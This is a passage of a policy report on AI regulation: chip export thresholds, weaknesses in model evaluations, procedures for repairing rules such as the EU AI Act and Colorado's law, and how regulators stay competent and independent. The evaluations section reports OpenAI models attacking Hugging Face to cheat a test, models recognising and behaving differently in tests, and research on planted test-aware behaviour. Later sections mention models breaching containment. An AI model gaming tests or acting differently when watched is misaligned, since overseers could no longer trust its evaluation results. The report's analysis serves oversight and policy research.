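The H800 scored more than three times the performance limit, yet Nvidia could sell it freely in China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote its software to use the slower connections between them efficiently.

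The officials who wrote the 2022 rule greatly overestimated how much slower connections between chips would hold back AI training. They had a sensible reason for including data exchange. Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow connections can waste much of the chips' speed. One could also defend the rule as a compromise that let Nvidia keep selling chips for ordinary uses.

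In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its data-exchange test and restricted any chip with a score of at least 4,800. It also added a limit on performance per square millimetre, to stop manufacturers from selling several small chips to do the work of a large one.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions began. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it reads from its memory faster, and memory speed often matters more for running a finished model than for training one. The revised rule therefore made it harder to train models in China, but did less to stop companies there from running them. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

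The 2023 revision was still an improvement, because Nvidia had to cut its chips' computing speed substantially to get below the limit. A measure is harder to design around if the only way to score lower is to lose the ability that worries the regulator.

### Tests that don't measure what the law assumes

AI laws depend heavily on tests of what models can do. Article 55 requires providers in the EU to evaluate their most capable models with state-of-the-art methods, and the American states require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. These duties achieve little if a good result doesn't mean the model is safe.

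The Next Web reported that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. If nobody had noticed, the score would have been worthless as a measure of how well the models could solve the test's tasks. Because the test was of hacking, a false score might have made the models look more dangerous, but cheating on a test of whether a model follows safety rules would make it look safer.

Many tests are also poorly designed. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. They asked whether each test measured what it claimed to, such as reasoning or safety, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only about 16% used statistical methods to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance. A law that required a certain score on such a test might mostly reward luck or familiarity with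 the format.

A harder problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) uses 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though recognition alone does not prove that it does.

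Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave about once instead of ten times, so its developer would report about a tenth of the true rate. The developer would not be lying, so a law that punishes only false or misleading statements made in bad faith would give the state no grounds to act.

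Researchers are working on remedies. In an experiment that Pistillo cites, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a slightly different style whenever it thought it was being tested. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when there were obvious signs of a test. The result is encouraging, but the habit was harmless and the researchers had planted it. The method might work less well on a model that had learned to hide something dangerous.

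Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the laws are mistaken here. Article 55 doesn't name a test, so the duty can improve as the science does, and the states let developers choose their own methods. But the state of the art may not be good enough, and these laws don't require developers to delay a release until it is. A test that reveals a dangerous ability gives a regulator good grounds to act, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, especially if the model could tell it was being tested.

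## Which procedures find and repair mistakes in a rule?

A duty to use state-of-the-art tests can improve without an amendment, but most technical errors stay in a rule until someone notices them and someone with the authority to change the text fixes them. Catching a mistake is cheaper before the rule binds, because no company has yet spent money complying with it. But the evidence is better afterwards, because people can see what the rule does.

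### Before a rule binds

In an impact assessment, officials define a problem, compare several ways of dealing with it, including doing nothing, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. In the EU, a Regulatory Scrutiny Board then reviews the draft and can ask for a better one. Impact assessments are good at catching rules that cost too much or achieve too little. In the early 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration considered loosening American limits on lead in petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency's economists calculated that removing nearly all the lead would bring benefits worth several times its cost, and in 1985 the agency cut the limit by about 90%.

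An assessment of a proposal can't cover what legislators add later. The Commission assessed its proposal for the AI Act in 2021, before legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, so the original assessment did not cover them.

Officials may also skip the work of assessing a rule. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points out that the Commission has formally agreed to assess initiatives likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. She examined three proposals, on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling, that the Commission had rushed because it considered them urgent. She found that Commission departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the corporate sustainability proposal. The Commission published its supporting evidence for the farming proposal after legislators had approved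 the law. She concluded that the shortcomings amounted to maladministration, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*.

Public comment brings in people who know things the drafters don't. Officials publish a draft, anyone may object, and the officials revise the text or explain why they won't. This works well for catching technical errors, because an engineer may immediately see that a requirement is impossible. Universities and civil society groups also supply much of the formal evidence in comments on AI.

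Comments are much less reliable as a poll. In 2025 the European Commission asked whether it should change the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses, and 547 people and organisations replied. Slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). A company that wrote only about paperwork would have been counted as content with the bans.

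Outside experts can go further than commenters if officials ask them to examine a whole draft. In 2006 the White House budget office proposed technical standards for federal risk assessments and asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. The reviewers called the draft "fundamentally flawed" and recommended withdrawing it, and the office never made it final. A similar review might have caught the requirement for error-free data in the first draft of the AI Act. Such a review would be harder to arrange for frontier AI because so many of the experts work for AI companies or hope to.

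Regulators can also try out a rule in a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and with agreed safeguards. The regulator learns which requirements the company can't understand or meet. Under the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, every EU member state must have access to at least one working sandbox by August 2027, and the AI Office may set up another for AI systems it supervises.

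There is little evidence that sandboxes improve rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital, but this doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules. Companies also choose whether to enter a sandbox, and those that do may be more careful than the ones a regulator most needs to understand. A randomised trial would avoid that problem, but there are too few frontier developers for a trial to distinguish a rule's effect from chance.

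### After a rule binds

Incident reports can reveal a mistake that nobody foresaw. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew and the air traffic controller had interpreted an approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly done the same thing in the same place. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The American authorities clarified the procedure after the crash, and in 1976 NASA began to run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry.

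The Commission used incidents in a similar way for its first yearly review of the AI Act. It sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, taken from an OECD database. Nearly half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the total and found a gap. The Act's ban on AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour did not cover systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because those systems don't manipulate the victim into doing anything.

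The EU has since banned such systems, with effect from 2 December 2026. But the review may have contributed little to the ban. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, dates the final agreement on the new text to 7 May, nearly two weeks before the Commission submitted its review. The database also relies mostly on media reports and gives only short summaries, so the review could miss whatever journalists missed. A legal duty to report incidents should produce better evidence, unless it defines an incident as narrowly as California does.

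Scheduled reviews make officials look for mistakes even when there is no scandal. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the AI Act's timetable. The Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, the supervision system by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029. The 2028 report must cover how many companies have entered the market and how many of them are small. These figures would help test the theory that safety rules keep out competitors.

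A review can come too early to find much. The first yearly review appeared more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary, yet most governments that responded still said they had too little experience to recommend changes. The yearly review is also limited in what it can change. One government asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, but most don't fit any listed use. The Commission can add uses only within eight broad areas, and it doesn't have to review those areas until 2028. The yearly review doesn't cover the compute threshold either. In California, the Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 does cover that law's compute threshold, because it examines the law's definitions.

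An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule lapses unless they renew it. When some American surveillance powers expired in 2015, Congress had to reconsider them. It restored most of them but ended the government's bulk collection of phone records. But an expiry date also lets a rule's opponents win by preventing a vote, which is how the American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004. The AI Act uses a milder version for the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. That power lasts five years but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

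### How quickly could anyone correct a threshold?

Incident reports and reviews can show that a compute threshold is out of date, but someone then has to change it. The European Commission's *Article 51* says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. After the Commission adopts one, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

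Designation should be faster for a single dangerous model below the threshold. *Article 52* lets the European Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The times below are rough estimates, counted from when the responsible officials accept that the threshold is wrong.

| Procedure | What has to happen | Likely time | Main limit |
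|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of one model, EU | The Commission decides | Weeks to months | It adds one model at a time and exempts none |
| Delegated act, EU | The Commission consults and adopts; Parliament and Council may object | Six months to a year | The Commission must settle on a new number |
| SB 53's yearly review | The department recommends, the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it | About a year | The legislature can ignore the advice |
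| Amendment of the AI Act | The Commission proposes; Parliament and Council agree | Eight months in 2025–26, but over three years for the original Act | It can reopen the rest of the law |
| Court challenge | Someone sues and a judge suspends or annuls the rule | Weeks for a suspension, often years for a final ruling | The judge can't choose a better number |
| Expiry date | The legislature renews or replaces the rule | Fixed in advance | If it does neither, there is no rule |

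These differences matter because a threshold becomes more outdated while officials work on it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, it falls by 42% during a six-month procedure.

The procedure has not been the main cause of delay in the EU. In spring 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the threshold "should be adjusted over time", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. But as Out-Law pointed out, the developments he mentioned support opposite changes. The large number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, and DeepSeek's success with less compute is a reason to lower it. About 20 months later, the threshold is still 10²⁵. At the same rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability would now be about a sixth of what it was then. A deadline for deciding whether to change the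 threshold might have helped more than a shorter procedure.

### Detailed rules or broad principles?

Legislators would have less to correct if they put fewer technical details into law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a duty to test models by a set protocol, with high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they cost more to enforce and companies can't be sure what they require.

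Suppose a law required developers to use one particular test of their models' knowledge of biological weapons. Two years later, new models might have seen the questions in training, so the score would mean very little, but any developer that ran the test would still have complied. A duty to assess the risk adequately would not go out of date like this. But to punish a bad assessment, the regulator would have to prove it inadequate, and the company's experts would disagree. Such a duty can also weaken without any amendment, if "adequate" gradually comes to mean whatever the leading companies do.

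Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. They also want governments to build expertise urgently. They say this advice rests partly on two assumptions. The first is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but their incentives don't match the public interest. The second is that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but are better placed to judge what companies do. If regulators can't judge this either, companies will in effect decide what the principles mean.

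SB 53 leaves safety practices to developers but provides little close oversight of them. The EU comes closer to combining the two, because the code of practice adds detail to the broad duty in the AI Act's Article 55 and the AI Office can challenge a provider's methods.

Dickinson prefers to rely on even more general law. He argues that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and that judges can apply old principles to new cases one at a time. He also warns of "ossification", in which rulemaking becomes so slow and legally risky that agencies stop updating their rules and turn to informal guidance, which is less open to scrutiny. Each extra check of the kind described above may catch a mistake in the first version of a rule, but requiring the same checks for every amendment contributes to ossification and makes later mistakes harder to fix.

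His alternative works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. Courts usually act after someone is injured and sues. They get many chances to improve the law on defective products or defamation, but might get only one with a model that helps someone start a pandemic. No company could compensate all the victims of a pandemic.

### Repair or retreat?

A procedure that lets officials repair a rule quickly also lets them weaken it quickly. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶, the strictest duties would no longer apply to models between the old and new thresholds. A reader couldn't tell from the delegated act alone whether this repaired the rule or weakened it, because that would depend on whether those models were harmless.

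Several signs help to distinguish repairing a rule from weakening it. People proposing a repair should name a specific fault, so that others can check whether it exists, and officials should publish their evidence before legislators vote. The new version should protect people at least as well as the old one was meant to, and it should not change much beyond what is needed to fix the fault. A legislature may decide it wants less protection because the old rule cost too much. That can be a legitimate choice, but its supporters shouldn't call it a technical correction.

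#### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, is the EU's largest revision of its AI rules so far. It was meant to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with delays in publishing standards and designating national authorities, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026). The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

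The postponement is 16 months for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a year for AI in regulated products, but its effect will last longer. A company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but others may never have to.

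The Commission originally wanted the rules for stand-alone systems to start six months after it confirmed that standards and other help were ready, and no later than December 2027. That would have tied the delay closely to its cause, but it would also have given companies with experts on the standards committee a reason to work slowly. The fixed dates remove that incentive, but companies will now get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

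Critics object to both the result and the process. EDRi thinks the Commission should never have proposed the Omnibus, which it says weakens the Act and emboldens industry lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* complains of weak evidence, a rushed timetable and "no proper impact assessment". ECNL's *AI Omnibus* adds that the Commission did not consult the Advisory Forum, which the Act provides for but which did not yet exist. AlgorithmWatch and ECNL both contributed to EDRi's analysis, so the three opinions are not independent. The Commission did consult people in other ways, and its proposal lists a public consultation, a call for evidence and a panel of small companies.

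The critics' case is strongest on the delay. The lack of standards was a real fault, but the public got no substitute protection during the delay. The EU could have first applied the duties that depend least on standards, such as keeping records, and postponed only the others.

Some of the other changes weakened the Act, and others strengthened it. The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now requires them only to support their staff's learning. The European Union's main argument was that the duty burdened smaller companies, but it relaxed the duty for large ones too. It also moved the AI requirements for machinery into a separate law, which must provide a consistent level of protection by August 2028. The ban on sexual images made without consent strengthened the Act. One of the least popular proposals failed. According to AlgorithmWatch,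 companies that classify their own systems as not high-risk will still have to register them, although the final law asks for fewer details.

#### Colorado's AI Act

Unlike the frontier laws, Colorado's law was meant to prevent discrimination. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to keep AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as who gets a job. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and that a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026.

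Legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024, but the replacement itself passed quickly. It was introduced on 1 May and became law on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The official cost estimate, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), is marked preliminary "due to time constraints".

The original law never took effect, so nobody could point to harm it had done or discrimination it had failed to prevent. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, told CBS News that the old law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). That is a political judgement about how much regulation the state could sustain. Holland & Knight (2026) also describes months of legal and political pressure,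 including opposition from the federal government.

Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the law drops yearly impact assessments but retains duties to disclose the use of AI and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is stricter in at least one respect, because a company can no longer use a contract to make someone else pay for its discriminatory use of AI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

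| Change | Did officials name a specific fault? | Protection afterwards | Repair or retreat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU postpones high-risk rules | Yes, late standards and authorities | Lower until the new dates, and for some products afterwards | A repair of the timetable that goes too far |
| EU moves AI in machinery to another law | Yes, overlapping requirements | Similar from August 2028, if the Commission completes the new rules | Repair, if completed |
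| EU relaxes the duty to train staff | Partly, the burden on small companies | Lower, even at large companies | Mostly retreat |
| EU bans AI that makes sexual images without consent | Yes, a gap in the existing bans | Higher | Repair |
| Colorado replaces its AI Act | No, mainly that it was too ambitious | Disclosure instead of a duty to prevent discrimination | Retreat |

Legislators can make it harder to weaken a rule without slowing down every correction. The Commission can remove a use from the AI Act's high-risk list by delegated act only if that use no longer poses a high risk and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Article 51 has no such test for raising the compute threshold, but legislators could add one that required the Commission to first publish evidence that the models it would release from the strictest duties posed no systemic risk. The Commission could still lower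 the threshold without meeting that test. This would tend to keep some harmless models under the strictest duties for too long, but their providers can already ask for an exemption.

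## How can a public regulator be kept competent and independent?

The Commission could only publish evidence that a group of models is safe if it had people able to test them. A regulator without its own experts has to rely on what developers say their models can do. But many of the people with the skill to test models work for the developers, so a regulator that avoids hiring from them may be less competent. One that does hire from them may become less independent, because the recruits may bring the industry's outlook with them or go easy on a company they hope to rejoin.

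### What Boeing didn't tell its regulator

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is among the best-documented examples of this problem. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

An American airliner can't enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that its design meets safety standards. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, and from 2009 Boeing chose and managed those employees. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them. The FAA at first kept most of the 737 MAX's certification plans for its own staff, but by late 2016 it had delegated 87% of them to Boeing's unit, according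 to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Boeing originally described MCAS as a system that worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The FAA's test pilots knew about this, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change.

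Boeing also knew that a pilot might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and that none of them told the agency. They also found that Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

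The FAA's mistakes were not all due to ignorance. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House investigators also described cases where FAA managers overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour. Hiring more engineers wouldn't have helped much if managers ignored their advice.

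Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees may speak to the FAA directly. Managers who interfere with them risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, and the FAA can't delegate work on certain critical features until it checks the assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also extended the airline industry's whistleblower protections to manufacturers' employees.

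Congress kept delegation. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines had also been very safe under the same system for most of the previous decade.

It is hard to say how well the reforms have worked. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The failure was in the factory rather than the design, so it is weak evidence about the new certification rules, but it casts doubt on how closely the FAA was supervising Boeing.

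### How far the comparison goes

Boeing changed a safety-critical feature of the 737 MAX late in development, under commercial pressure, while officials were working from an old description of it. A regulator could end up in the same position if a company keeps training a frontier model after its safety tests. In both industries, the people most likely to notice such a change work for the company.

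But the FAA had certification work to delegate, with the power to refuse to certify an aircraft and decades of detailed standards to apply. No American authority has to approve an AI model before release, so a developer's safety team answers only to the developer, whereas Boeing's engineers also owed a duty to the FAA, even if some did not fulfil it. Aircraft accidents are also hard to hide, and a separate agency investigates them, whereas outsiders might never hear about a model that escaped its test environment.

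AI should be easier to regulate than aircraft in one respect, because an official with access to a model can run thousands of tests on an exact copy, at little cost and without endangering a pilot. But it is hard to know which tests to run. Aviation engineers broadly agree on how to show that a wing is strong enough, while AI researchers have no comparable method for showing that a model is safe.

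### Who in government understands frontier AI?

Three public bodies do most of this work in Europe and the United States. The European Union's body has strong powers, the British body has more specialists, and the American body has neither advantage.

| Body | Powers over developers | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, evaluate models, require changes, restrict sales and impose fines | Over 140, of whom over 40 work on AI safety | €46.5 million at the start | Compulsory if the office demands it |
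| UK AI Security Institute | None | About 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical | Roughly $80 million a year | Voluntary |
| US centre, until recently called CAISI | None | About a dozen in 2024 | $10 million a year | Voluntary |

#### The EU AI Office

The AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

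A regulator can have the power to inspect a model and still not know when to use it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business site Yicai. The office now has a complaints tool for the public, another for businesses that build on a model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so it may hear about the next incident sooner.

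The safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office is small but fairly technical. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that most of the staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. It also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency could examine Anthropic's Mythos model because Anthropic had offered access. At that time, before August, the Commission could only ask for access.

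Recruitment at the EU AI Office has been slow from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* complained that the office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its creation. Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave some of the reasons: recruitment takes months, staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. According to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the office planned to hire 53 more people, but partly for new duties, supervising AI systems and running a sandbox.

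A scientific panel supplies some of the missing expertise. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity, and they can alert the office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes how they contributed questions to the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, including a request for every instance in which a model had breached containment. Asking for every instance doesn't let the companies choose which incidents to discuss, but the answers still come from the companies. Three advocacy groups have asked the EU, in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their computing and test results.

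#### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute has recruited much faster. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Transformer reports that the institute's senior recruits include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, and that at least two people left the EU's AI Office for the institute in 2025.

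Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers, so they couldn't make a developer do anything. They described the institutes' relationship with industry as productively close but warned that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to be tactful, since a company that dislikes a published finding can offer less access next time. But companies may be franker with scientists who can't fine them.

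The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, has had a much worse year. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has also stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

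This last claim comes from two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, but the lack of published findings may matter more than whom the centre reports to, because it leaves outsiders no way to tell whether anyone has softened the centre's conclusions.

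Some of the pressure for a stronger centre comes from industry. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent examiner, or it may prefer a federal body without powers to state regulators that can sue.

### Ways to keep experts without losing independence

If a regulator's budget depends on a yearly vote, a legislature that industry has won over can cut it. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the American centre into law with $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent levy on developers, such as New York's, is harder to cut.

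Levies also carry risks. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration in return for review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, which could switch regulators if they disliked it. It earned more than a tenth of its revenue from Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. A levy on AI developers should therefore not be tied to negotiated deadlines, and no developer should be able to avoid it by choosing another regulator.

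Paying a regulator's staff more would cost little by the industry's standards. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. That is five times the American centre's whole budget, but it would be a small levy if spread across several companies with revenues in the billions. These salaries would still not match the best private offers, so a regulator would also have to rely on people who want to do public work.

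The evidence on moves between regulator and industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that those who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher, perhaps because a reputation for skill got them the job. A long ban on joining the industry would stop some favours but also put off good candidates in a field where skills go out of date quickly. Narrower limits seem better for AI. Recruits could stay out of decisions about a former employer, sell any shares in it, and not lobby former colleagues for a few years after leaving the regulator.

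Publishing a list of meetings takes little effort, and such lists made it possible to count how often senior Commission officials met the AI industry. The lists would be more useful if they included the documents that companies handed over, but requiring officials to disclose more may move more business to private dinners.

#### A third party at the table

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a bolder remedy, "tripartism", in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public interest group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. A company would gain little by winning over the regulator, because the group could still act. Companies might win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

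Many American states have something similar, a publicly funded advocate who argues for consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators were less generous to utilities in states with such an advocate. Those states may have been friendlier to consumers anyway, but the result is encouraging.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum gives non-commercial interests a role, but only an advisory one. Uuk reports that in November 2026 its members elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests. An advocate acting as a full third party would need to see a developer's confidential test results, some of which could help people make weapons. Security clearances would reduce that risk but leave fewer advocates to choose from. It is also harder to decide who should represent the public on AI than on electricity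 bills, because someone worried about extinction and someone worried about discrimination might want quite different things from the same negotiation.

#### Whistleblowers

An employee who reports a danger gives the regulator facts that the company didn't choose to share. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds from the years 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became known said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

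These numbers suggest that a ban on retaliation is not enough and that rewards help. California's SB 53 offers protection without a reward, and only to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a falsified log would have to rely on other laws. Broader protection would give a small office more mistaken reports to sort through, and a large reward might tempt people to wait until a problem was serious enough to earn them more. Rewards also work best when they are a share of a large fine. A tenth of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000, which is not much to someone risking a career at a frontier lab.

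#### More than one regulator

Several authorities with power over the same company are harder to win over than one. If California's attorney general declined to act on a misleading safety report, New York's still might. But companies would have to duplicate paperwork and would sometimes receive conflicting instructions, and each authority might wait for another to act first.

The regulators' powers have to overlap, though. The savings banks could choose their regulator, which encouraged regulators to compete for their business. A developer that has to satisfy both California and New York can't play one off against the other in the same way.

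A regulator should also not have to promote the industry it regulates. Until 2010, one American agency both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. The government split it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The AI Office has a similar conflict, because its job includes promoting what the European Commission calls "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". The American centre appears to have one too, since it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

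### Should AI have its own agency?

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare American technology policy to software that engineers have patched too often. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It had no law designed for this, so it used export controls, which were written for another purpose. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations, and the public had little chance to see why it had imposed or dropped it.

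Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want a regulator for AI alone. In her view, new regimes are far easier to control than old ones, and the companies are asking for this one along with immunity from antitrust law and the preemption of state laws. She would rather strengthen product liability, consumer protection and criminal law, and let state attorneys general and private citizens enforce them, who could continue even if companies captured the federal government.

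The industry is less united than this suggests. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry-run body. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Teachout's argument from liability is strong for ordinary injuries. She notes that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Her argument, like Dickinson's case for relying on general law, is weaker for catastrophes. Investors have kept funding developers whose leaders say their product could be disastrous, although she expects investors to avoid such companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Courts also need someone to explain what went wrong inside a model, and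 a public agency could supply evidence that an injured person could not afford to gather.

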